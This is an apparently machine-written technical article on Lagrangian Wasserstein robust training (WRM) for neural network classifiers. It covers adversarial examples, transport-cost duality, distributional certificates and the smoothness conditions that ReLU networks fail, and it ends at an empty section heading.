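# Lagrangian Wasserstein robust training and its distributional certificates

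## Background: adversarial inputs, transport cost and two kinds of guarantee

Lagrangian Wasserstein robust training is a method for training neural networks to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. During training, a simulated adversary moves each input to increase the network's loss, subject to a penalty proportional to the squared distance moved. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi introduced the method for neural networks, under the label WRM, in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017); the current version of the paper also lists Riccardo Volpi as an author. "Wasserstein" refers to a measure of distance between data distributions, and "Lagrangian" to the use of a penalty instead of a fixed limit. Under conditions on the loss and the penalty, the method also yields a certificate, which is a proven upper bound on the network's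 average loss under any data distribution close to the original one.

### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier takes an input, such as an image's pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network's output also depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and about 3 when it is 0.05.

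Training aims to minimize the average loss over the population $P_0$ that the inputs come from, written $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$. We can't compute this average from a finite sample, so ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples instead (empirical risk minimization). At each step, the training program takes a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, which is a list of slopes, one per parameter. It then moves the parameters a short step downhill and repeats the process many thousands of times.

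One can also differentiate the loss with respect to the input $x$ while holding the parameters fixed. This gradient shows which changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest, and an attacker with access to the network needs little more than that.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although the network classified the original correctly. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a panda picture that a network labels a wombat after the addition of noise too faint for a person to see.

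Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to $x + r$, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label. Their attack therefore already penalized the size of the change, as WRM does during training.

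Their search succeeded on every sample they tried, for all the networks they studied. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, two of their networks made no errors on the training images. Changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of both to 0% on those images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label. A network can thus tolerate random noise well but fail completely under a much smaller change chosen by an attacker. The attacker does not need the exact network, since a fair share of the altered images also fooled networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on different data.

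Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness mainly to the near-linear behaviour of these networks. In a linear function, moving every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in its own uphill direction raises the output by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so several hundred negligible effects can add up to a large one. The argument leads to an attack that needs a single gradient:

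$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on examples of this sort and reduced its error on the MNIST test set.

### Training against the worst input within a radius

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this practice into the form that most later work uses. The adversary may move each input anywhere within a fixed radius $\varepsilon$, free of charge, and training seeks the parameters that do best against the worst such move:

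$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization finds an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network against that attack. We call this "hard-budget adversarial training" because the radius is a hard limit for each input separately. Mądry and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any single pixel, but the same formula works with other norms.

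A small inner maximum would mean that no attack within the radius could succeed, but the maximum is hard to compute because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input. Mądry and colleagues searched for the maximum with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step uphill in the loss and moves the result back into the permitted region if it has left. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tested.

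Mądry and colleagues also tried to find out how much the search was missing. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five examples from the two datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. They acknowledge that it cannot rule out an isolated maximum with a higher loss.

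Such a search also gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the loss at any point it finds is at or below the true maximum. A claim of safety needs an upper bound, since a network that has withstood many attacks may still fail against the next one.

### Certificates for single inputs

A robustness certificate supplies the upper bound. It is a mathematical proof, normally produced by a computation, that some quantity stays below a stated value for one network, whatever the adversary does within one set of permitted changes. In engineering, by contrast, certification is a third party's written assurance that a product meets its requirements. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, reviewed 217 papers and concluded that no method yet existed for certifying machine-learning software in this regulatory sense.

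The more familiar kind of guarantee is the per-input certificate, a proof that the network's prediction is the same at every point within distance $r$ of a given input $x$. Typically, it guarantees something like a particular image keeping the label "panda" under every change of Euclidean length up to 0.5.

In 2017 one way to obtain such proofs was exact verification. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a solver for networks built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The user encodes the network and the property as a system of constraints, and the solver determines whether any input violates the property. If none does, the property is certain to hold. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and the network is linear only once every unit's state is fixed. With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A good solver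 skips nearly all of them, but the worst-case work still grows exponentially with the number of units. The solver was tested on networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. These networks were an order of magnitude larger than earlier techniques could analyse, but still far smaller than an ordinary image classifier.

### Transport cost and Wasserstein distance

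A certificate can also bound an average over a population, in which case the permitted changes are to the population as a whole. Deciding which populations count as near the original requires a distance between distributions, and transport cost provides one.

A distribution is like a set of sand piles, one at each possible input, each holding that input's share of the total. Turning distribution $P$ into distribution $Q$ means moving sand from the piles of $P$ to those of $Q$. The transport cost $c$ is the cost of moving one unit of sand from one place to another. In WRM, it is the squared Euclidean distance between the inputs if the labels match and infinite otherwise, so the adversary can alter an image but not its correct label.

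A coupling is a complete transport plan. Formally it is a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs $(z, z')$, where $z$ and $z'$ each consist of an input and its label, such that the first members of the pairs follow $P$ and the second members follow $Q$. A coupling may split a pile and send its parts to different places. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest coupling:

$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

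Suppose all inputs are single numbers with the same label. Let $P$ place a third of its mass at each of 0, 2 and 4, and let $Q$ place a third at each of 2, 4 and 6. One plan shifts every point up by 2. Another leaves the points at 2 and 4 in place and moves the point at 0 to 6.

| Starting point | Goes to (shift) | Squared distance | Goes to (jump) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
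| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | | 4 | | 12 |

The shift has the lower cost, and no other plan improves on it. The mean of $P$ is 2 and the mean of $Q$ is 4, so the average displacement is 2 under any plan. The average of a set of squares is at least the square of their average, so every plan costs at least $2^2 = 4$. The shift attains this bound, so $W_c(P,Q) = 4$. With plain distance as the cost, the two plans would have tied at 2, but squaring gives one long move a higher cost than several short moves of the same total length.

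The budget $\rho$ is the largest average transport cost allowed to the adversary. With this cost, $\rho$ is in squared units, so the matching radius is $\sqrt{\rho}$. For example, a budget of 0.01 corresponds to a radius of 0.1, and doubling the radius takes four times the budget. The budget and radius are easy to confuse when comparing papers, because many authors include the square root in the definition and report the result, usually written $W_2$, as the distance.

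### Certificates for a population

A distributional certificate is a proven number $B$ such that

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big] \le B.$$

The average loss is at most $B$ on every population that the adversary can reach from $P_0$ within budget $\rho$. The bound can also apply to the error rate, which is the average of a loss that equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Unlike a per-input certificate, which covers a specific image and everything around it, a distributional certificate bounds only averages over populations, so the model can still fail on particular inputs when $B$ is low.

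In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, written in parallel with the work on WRM, Staib and Jegelka proved that the distributional adversary is at least as strong as one who moves each input separately within a matching radius. If every input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the average squared distance is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the altered population lies within budget $\rho = \varepsilon^2$. A distributional certificate at that budget therefore also bounds the objective of hard-budget adversarial training in the Euclidean norm.

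The converse does not hold, because a distributional adversary can perturb some inputs less in order to perturb others beyond the pointwise limit. Researchers therefore treat robustness to pointwise and distributional attacks as separate aims. For example, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) takes networks that already resist pointwise attacks and fine-tunes them against distributional ones, while trying to preserve their pointwise robustness.

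### The origin of the method

When WRM appeared on 29 October 2017, existing work offered either attacks and defences that did well in experiments but had no guarantees, or exact verification, which gave strong guarantees for small networks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi wanted a guarantee that took little more computation than ordinary training, so they settled for a weaker one about average loss over nearby populations. They also replaced the fixed budget with a penalty per unit of transport cost. If the loss is smooth in the input and the penalty is high enough, the adversary's problem for each input has a single peak, which gradient steps can find. The abstract claims "moderate levels of robustness" with little extra computational or statistical burden, and good performance against imperceptible perturbations.

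*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) counts the smoothness condition among the strong assumptions that have kept certificates of this type from wide use on large datasets and modern networks.

The paper's original title was "Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training", which Staib and Jegelka use when they cite it. By its oral presentation at ICLR 2018, the title had changed to "Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training", and the last revision, from May 2020, has the same title.

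Staib and Jegelka kept the budget as a hard constraint on the whole training set, so their algorithm has to record how much of the budget each example uses. Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty on transport cost removes this bookkeeping, because the adversary's problem then splits into a separate one for each example. However, they pointed out that no formula gives the penalty weight that corresponds to a desired budget.

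## Replacing the budget by a penalty

Let $\mathcal{L}(\rho)$ be the worst average loss within budget $\rho$. A distributional certificate is an upper bound on $\mathcal{L}(\rho)$. No program can compute $\mathcal{L}(\rho)$ directly, because it is a supremum over every distribution near $P_0$, and describing even one distribution over images can take infinitely many numbers. WRM relies on a duality theorem that replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number, the penalty $\gamma$, and a separate maximization for each input.

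### The robust surrogate

Suppose the adversary has no budget but pays $\gamma$ units of loss for each unit of transport cost. The most it can get out of an example $z_0 = (x_0, y_0)$, after paying, is the robust surrogate:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z_0, z)\big\}.$$

Leaving $z_0$ unchanged incurs no penalty, so the surrogate is never below the ordinary loss at $z_0$. At $\gamma = 0$ the surrogate is the highest loss anywhere in the input space, and it falls as $\gamma$ rises.

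With squared Euclidean cost, we can picture the loss as a curve over the inputs, with an upward-opening parabola above it that has its lowest point at $x_0$ and steepness $\gamma$. If we lower the parabola until it touches the curve, the height of its lowest point is $\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0)$, and the adversary moves $x_0$ to the point of contact. A larger $\gamma$ makes the parabola narrower, which keeps the point of contact closer to $x_0$.

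The surrogate gives an upper bound on $\mathcal{L}(\rho)$ in a few lines. Take any distribution $P$ within budget $\rho$, and a coupling $\pi$ that pairs each original example $z_0$ with a moved example $z$ at an average cost of at most $\rho$. By the definition of the surrogate, every pair satisfies

$$\ell(\theta; z) \le \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) + \gamma\, c(z_0, z).$$

Now average both sides over the coupling. The moved examples follow $P$ and the originals follow $P_0$, so

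$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; z)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(z_0,z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0)].$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $P$, so it bounds the average loss on every distribution within the budget. The bound holds for every $\gamma \ge 0$ and does not require the loss to be smooth, since smoothness matters only for computing $\phi_\gamma$.

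### When the bound is exact

Each $\gamma$ gives a valid bound, so the lowest of these bounds is valid too. The duality theorem says that the lowest one is exact:

$$\mathcal{L}(\rho) = \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0)\big]\Big\} \qquad \text{for } \rho > 0.$$

Two groups published proofs within days of each other in April 2016. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, assumed that the loss has a finite average under $P_0$ and is upper semicontinuous, so it may jump up at a point but not down. Any continuous loss meets the second condition. They also assumed that the cost is lower semicontinuous and is zero only when nothing moves. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, took the cost to be a power of a distance and gave a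 proof by constructing distributions whose average loss approaches the bound. Both results allow $P_0$ to be any distribution, whereas earlier ones required a finite sample.

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a shorter argument that uses only the shape of $\mathcal{L}$ as a function of $\rho$. This function never decreases, and it is concave, so extra budget has diminishing returns. To see why it is concave, suppose one distribution can be reached with budget $\rho_1$ and another with budget $\rho_2$. Their half-and-half mixture can be reached with budget $(\rho_1+\rho_2)/2$, and its average loss is halfway between theirs. The worst-case loss at that budget is therefore at least halfway between the worst-case losses at $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$.

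The curve $\mathcal{L}$ is concave, so it is the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie above it. The lowest such line with slope $\gamma$ meets the vertical axis at $\sup_\rho\{\mathcal{L}(\rho) - \gamma\rho\}$. This intercept is the highest population loss an adversary can achieve after subtracting a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of budget, and it equals $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]$. At budget $\rho$ the line has height $\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]$, and minimizing this height over $\gamma$ gives $\mathcal{L}(\rho)$. The minimizing $\gamma$ is the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ at $\rho$, which is the rate at which extra budget lets the adversary increase the loss.

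Duality arguments in optimization often need a concave objective, and a neural network's loss is far from concave in its input. The proof holds however many peaks the loss has, because it mixes distributions and never averages two images.

If the loss grows faster than the transport cost at large distances, both sides of the equality are infinite, because the adversary can move a tiny share of the mass very far at little average cost. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) ran into this in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* with squared error, whose worst case is infinite if the cost is distance raised to any power below 2. This does not happen with a continuous loss on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, because no mass can move far.

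The equality can also fail at a budget of exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues put all the mass at the point 0, with a loss of 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The worst-case loss is 0 when the budget is zero and 1 when it is positive, but the dual formula gives 1 in both cases.

### One search per input

The same theorem has a version with the penalty in place of the budget:

$$\sup_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; z)] - \gamma W_c(P,P_0)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0)\big].$$

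The equation turns the search over whole distributions on its left side into an average of separate searches, one per input, on its right side. With the penalty rate fixed, moving an input benefits the adversary whenever the loss rises by more than the penalty for that move, regardless of what happens to the other inputs. The adversary's best transport plan therefore sends each input to its own maximizer, and a training program can process a small batch without using the rest of the dataset.

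This step swaps an average with a supremum. Zhang and colleagues call the condition for the swap the interchangeability principle and show that the dual formula holds for every positive budget if and only if the swap is valid for every positive $\gamma$. This condition is a technical requirement about measurability that continuous losses and costs satisfy.

Blanchet and Murthy worked out the surrogate for a loss that is 1 on some closed set and 0 elsewhere. If the set consists of the misclassified inputs, the average loss is the error rate. Let $d$ be the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest misclassified input with the same true label. Then

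$$\phi_\gamma = \max(0,\; 1 - \gamma d^2).$$

An input closer than $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ to an error moves to it, and an input farther away does not move. A partial move would incur a penalty without increasing the loss.

This loss also shows why the adversary sometimes has to split an input's mass. Suppose the population consists of one correctly classified image, the nearest error is at distance 1, and the budget is 0.25. Moving all the mass by 0.5 uses the whole budget without causing an error. Moving a quarter of the mass the full distance also uses the whole budget, but it raises the error rate to 25%. The dual formula gives the same value, because $0.25\gamma + \max(0, 1-\gamma)$ has its minimum of 0.25 at $\gamma = 1$.

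Gao and Kleywegt showed that if a worst-case distribution exists for $N$ training examples, there is one on at most $N+1$ points. Each example moves to a single point, except that one may have its mass split between two.

### Setting what the adversary may change

The transport cost also determines which changes are possible, because an adversary with a finite budget cannot make a change of infinite cost. WRM assigns infinite cost to changing a label, so the supremum in the surrogate runs over $x$ only, with the label fixed at $y_0$. If that cost were finite, the adversary could raise the loss by changing the label without changing the image. For a two-class network that gives the correct label probability 0.95, swapping the label would raise the loss from about 0.05 to about 3. The increase would be larger for a more confident network, so training against this adversary would penalize confident,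 correct predictions.

Because the labels are fixed, every transport plan of finite cost keeps each example in its class, so every population within the budget has the same share of each class as the training data. A hospital where a disease is twice as common as in the training data is therefore at infinite distance, even if the images within each class have the same distribution.

An infinite cost can confine the adversary to part of an image in the same way. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* suggests a cost that is infinite for any change outside a small fixed region. The adversary then searches only over the pixels in that region, which a program can do by setting the gradient to zero everywhere else. A sticker that could go anywhere would need a different cost, finite for any change that fits inside some patch of the given size. The surrogate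 would then be the largest value over all patch positions, and computing it would take one search per position.

The short proof of the upper bound covers all these costs, since a plan with finite average cost gives zero probability to moves of infinite cost. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, however, state the exact theorem for continuous, finite costs and then adapt the surrogate to fixed labels, while the theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows infinite costs directly.

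### What a fixed penalty gives up

To use the exact formula for a chosen budget, one would have to find the best $\gamma$ for that budget, and to do so again whenever the network changes. WRM skips this. It fixes $\gamma$ before training and minimizes the average surrogate,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta; x, y)\big],$$

with the training examples standing in for $P_0$. The term $\gamma\rho$ drops out because it doesn't depend on $\theta$.

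The budget then comes out as a result. Let $T_\gamma(z_0)$ be the point to which the penalized adversary moves $z_0$. The achieved budget is the average cost of these moves:

$$\hat\rho = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[c(z_0, T_\gamma(z_0))\big].$$

With $\gamma$ fixed, the upper bound is tight at budget $\hat\rho$. Each moved example has a loss of $\phi_\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times its transport cost, so the average loss after the moves is $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma] + \gamma\hat\rho$, which equals the upper bound for this budget. The moved population lies within the budget, so no other population within it has a higher average loss.

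The achieved budget $\hat\rho$ depends on the network as well as on $\gamma$. As training flattens the loss around the examples, the adversary gains less by moving them and so moves them less, which shrinks $\hat\rho$ even though $\gamma$ stays the same. Two networks trained with the same $\gamma$ can have quite different budgets. For their comparisons in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi therefore trained with WRM first, measured $\hat\rho$, and set the radius for the competing methods to $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$.

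Someone who needs a particular budget could adjust $\gamma$ during training, raising it when $\hat\rho$ is above the target and lowering it when $\hat\rho$ is below. But a large budget may require a $\gamma$ too low for the adversary's problem to be solvable, and keeping that problem solvable is the reason for fixing $\gamma$. Some budgets may also have no matching $\gamma$. In the single-image example, no mass moves when $\gamma$ is above 1 and all of it moves when $\gamma$ is below 1, so $\hat\rho$ jumps from 0 to 1 and never equals 0.25. Such jumps cannot happen when every input has a single maximizer that changes smoothly with $\gamma$.

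### Two inputs under a penalty and under a hard budget

A small example shows how the penalized adversary divides its spending. Take a population of two equally likely inputs, each of which can move along a line. The loss has slope 1 at the first input and 0.1 at the second, with curvature $L = 1$ at both. Moving an input with slope $s$ by a distance $\delta$ raises its loss by $s\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta^2$ and costs $\gamma\delta^2$. The adversary maximizes

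$$s\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta^2 - \gamma\delta^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta = \frac{s}{2\gamma - L}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the displacements are 1 and 0.1. The transport costs are 1 and 0.01, so their average is $\hat\rho = 0.505$. The losses rise by 1.5 and 0.015, an average of 0.7575.

Hard-budget adversarial training with the matching radius, $\sqrt{0.505} \approx 0.71$, moves both inputs by 0.71. The losses rise by about 0.963 and 0.324, or about 0.643 on average.

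| | Penalty, $\gamma = 1$ | Hard budget, radius 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement of the steep input | 1 | 0.71 |
| Displacement of the flat input | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Average squared distance | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Average rise in loss | 0.7575 | 0.643 |

Both adversaries move the inputs by the same average squared distance, and the curvature adds 0.2525 to the average loss in both cases, so the whole difference in average loss comes from the slopes. The penalized adversary uses 99% of its total squared distance on the steep input, where the loss initially rises ten times as fast with distance. The hard-budget adversary has a separate limit for each input, so it can't move the steep input more than 0.71, even if it moves the flat input less.

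The example also illustrates the duality theorem. The table below gives the achieved budget for several penalties and the upper bound that each penalty yields on the rise in average loss at a budget of 0.505.

| $\gamma$ | Displacements | $\hat\rho$ | Upper bound at budget 0.505 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 and 0.5 | 12.6 | 1.57 |
| 0.75 | 2 and 0.2 | 2.02 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 and 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.7575 |
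| 2 | 0.33 and 0.033 | 0.056 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.11 and 0.011 | 0.006 | 2.55 |

Every bound holds, but only $\gamma = 1$ gives the true worst case. The achieved budget is very sensitive to $\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is small. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.75 to 0.6 multiplies the budget by more than six, and at 0.5 the formula breaks down because the penalty term no longer grows faster than the loss.

The preference for steep inputs is general. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) showed that for a smooth loss, the worst-case rise within radius $\sqrt{\rho}$ is $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the root-mean-square length of the input gradient, with an error of at most $L\rho$. For a small hard budget, the worst-case rise is about $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the average length. The root mean square exceeds the average whenever the lengths differ, and it gives much more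 weight to the largest ones. In the example, the root mean square is 0.71 and the average is 0.55.

For linear regression with squared error, Stefansson and colleagues proved an exact version. They kept the target values fixed by assigning infinite transport cost to changing them, as WRM does with labels. The worst case over all distributions within the budget then equals the worst case in adversarial training where each sample has its own radius and the average squared radius stays within the budget. In the worst case, each radius is proportional to the size of the model's error on that sample, so the points the model fits worst move the farthest.

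Something similar happens in classification with cross-entropy. In a two-class problem, the slope of the loss is the slope of the network's score (the log-odds of the correct label) times the probability given to the wrong label. That probability is 0.5 when the network rates both labels equally likely and 0.05 when it gives the correct label a probability of 95%. If the score is equally sensitive at both inputs, the slope of the loss is ten times as large in the first case, the same ratio as in the example. WRM therefore mostly alters the difficult examples before training on them, and leaves the easy ones nearly unchanged.

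## Choosing the penalty: how smooth the loss must be

In the example with two inputs, the loss had curvature $L = 1$, and the formula for the adversary's move failed at $\gamma = 0.5$. Any loss with bounded curvature has a similar threshold for $\gamma$, above which the adversary's problem has the single peak that WRM relies on. Below the threshold, gradient ascent may stop at a peak that isn't the highest, which makes the computed surrogate too small. A certificate based on that surrogate may be false.

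### Why a high penalty leaves a single peak

A loss has smoothness constant $L$ if its input gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta; x', y) - \nabla_x\ell(\theta; x, y)\| \le L\,\|x'-x\|.$$

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and the smoothness condition keeps them all between $-L$ and $L$.

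Let $f(x) = \ell(\theta; x, y_0) - \gamma\|x - x_0\|^2$ be the function that the adversary maximizes. By Taylor expansion around any point $x$, the loss at another point $x'$ satisfies

$$\ell(x') \le \ell(x) + \langle\nabla\ell(x),\, x'-x\rangle + \tfrac{L}{2}\|x'-x\|^2.$$

The squared distance has an exact expansion:

$$\|x'-x_0\|^2 = \|x-x_0\|^2 + 2\langle x-x_0,\, x'-x\rangle + \|x'-x\|^2.$$

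Multiplying the second line by $\gamma$ and subtracting it from the first gives

$$f(x') \le f(x) + \langle\nabla f(x),\, x'-x\rangle - \frac{2\gamma - L}{2}\,\|x'-x\|^2.$$

If $\gamma > L/2$, the last term is negative whenever $x' \ne x$, and $f$ is strongly concave. At a point where the gradient of $f$ is zero, the middle term vanishes, so every other point has a lower value and this point is the global maximum, even if the loss alone has many peaks.

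Gradient ascent on $f$ takes a simple form when the step size is $1/(2\gamma)$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_0 + \frac{\nabla_x\ell(\theta; x_k, y_0)}{2\gamma}.$$

By the definition of $L$, each step multiplies the distance to the maximizer by at most $L/(2\gamma)$. This factor is one half when $\gamma = L$, so fifteen steps shrink the distance by a factor of at least about 33,000. With $\gamma = 0.55L$ the factor rises to 0.91, and fifteen steps may leave 24% of the distance. Clipping pixels to their valid range after each step preserves this bound, because clipping never moves two points farther apart.

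Strong concavity also gives an upper bound when the search stops early. Maximizing the right-hand side of the inequality for $f(x')$ over $x'$ gives

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) \le f(x) + \frac{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}{2(2\gamma - L)}.$$

The attack search in hard-budget adversarial training has no such bound.

A high penalty weakens the adversary. The displacement in the two-input example, $s/(2\gamma - L)$, is an upper limit for any loss with a gradient of length $s$ at $x_0$, and it equals $s/L$ when $\gamma = L$. Multiplying both $L$ and $\gamma$ by ten cuts this limit to a tenth and the corresponding budget to a hundredth. As Gao notes, the penalty that gives the exact worst case tends to be large when the budget is close to zero, so small budgets are most likely to satisfy the condition.

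### Why some papers require $L$ and others $L/2$

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* gives the condition $\gamma \ge L$ for any transport cost that is 1-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as half the squared distance. The plain squared distance curves twice as much, so $\gamma \ge L/2$ is enough. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) write the penalty with a factor of one half, which brings the threshold back to $L$.

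| Penalty on a move $\delta$ | Strongly concave if |
|---|---|
| $\gamma$ times any 1-strongly convex cost | $\gamma > L$ |
| $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ | $\lambda > L$ |
| $\gamma\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ | $\gamma > L/2$ |

The last two rows describe the same penalty, with $\lambda = 2\gamma$. A value of $0.8L$ is high enough for $\gamma$ in the last row but too low for $\lambda$, so copying the number from one paper's code to another's without converting it can lose the guarantee. If the penalty exactly equals the threshold, $f$ is still concave but may have many maximizers.

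The condition also requires a cost that curves in every direction. The squared largest pixel change fails this requirement because slightly changing any pixel other than the most changed one adds nothing to the cost. Subtracting this cost therefore can't cancel the curvature of the loss in those directions, and Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi use a heuristic for this cost instead.

### Why ReLU networks fail the condition

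The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. The input gradient of the loss can jump there too, even when the input changes by an arbitrarily small amount, so no finite $L$ exists.

Suppose the loss is $\max(0, x)$ for a single number $x$, with $\gamma = 10$ and $x_0 = -0.01$. The slope at $x_0$ is zero, so gradient ascent stays there and returns a surrogate of 0. But moving to 0.04 raises the loss by 0.04 and incurs a penalty of $10 \times 0.05^2 = 0.025$, so the true surrogate is 0.015. Gradient ascent fails in the same way from every starting point less than $1/(4\gamma)$ to the left of zero. A higher penalty narrows this region but never removes it. Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, creates the same kind of kink.

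Better starting points do not solve the problem in general. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* proves that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for a huge class of problems that researchers believe have none. The proof uses a construction by Katz and colleagues, who developed the Reluplex solver, that encodes 3-SAT problems in ReLU networks. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition offers three alternatives. A program that finds the highest loss can also determine whether the loss reaches a given level, and a manageable number of such answers is enough to solve any 3-SAT problem.

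The lemma covers an adversary that may move each coordinate freely within an interval. It does not treat the penalized problem directly, although the paper's main text cites it as proof that the surrogate is NP-hard to compute for ReLU networks. It also shows only that some choice of weights makes the problem hard, not how hard the problem is for a typical trained network.

The search is guaranteed to be easy only if $L$ is finite and the penalty $\gamma$ is above $L/2$, so smoothness alone is not enough. For example, the softplus function $\ln(1+e^{\beta x})/\beta$ is smooth but stays within $0.7/\beta$ of ReLU everywhere. When $\beta$ is large, the search problem for a softplus network can be almost the same as for a ReLU network. The second derivative of softplus reaches $\beta/4$, so the threshold for $\gamma$ rises as $\beta$ grows.

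### Activations that satisfy it

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation gives a finite $L$ for any fixed weights, provided the rest of the network and the loss are smooth. Cross-entropy is a smooth function of the network's outputs. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi recommend the sigmoid or the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals $x$ for positive $x$ and $e^x - 1$ otherwise.

| Activation | Largest slope | Largest second derivative (absolute value) |
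|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | unbounded |
| ELU | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 1 | 0.77 |
| Softplus ($\beta = 1$) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.096 |

The condition requires only a continuous slope, which ELU has even though its second derivative jumps at zero. Some versions of ELU multiply the negative part by a scale parameter, and any scale other than 1 brings back a kink at zero.

A network's curvature depends on its weights as much as on its activation, so a sigmoid network won't necessarily have low curvature even though the numbers for the sigmoid are small. Because $\tanh(x) = 2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(2x) - 1$, a sigmoid unit with its input and output weights doubled has the same curvature as a tanh unit with the original weights.

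Switching from ReLU seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. Farnia and colleagues found similar generalization with ELU and ReLU in their experiments, although their theory excludes ReLU. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi compared the two activations on points in the plane, labelled by their distance from the origin. After WRM training, the ELU network's decision boundary was symmetric around the origin and the ReLU network's was lopsided. They attribute the difference to the missing guarantee for ReLU, but the networks had only two hidden layers, with four and two units, so the result is mainly an illustration.

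### Bounding the curvature layer by layer

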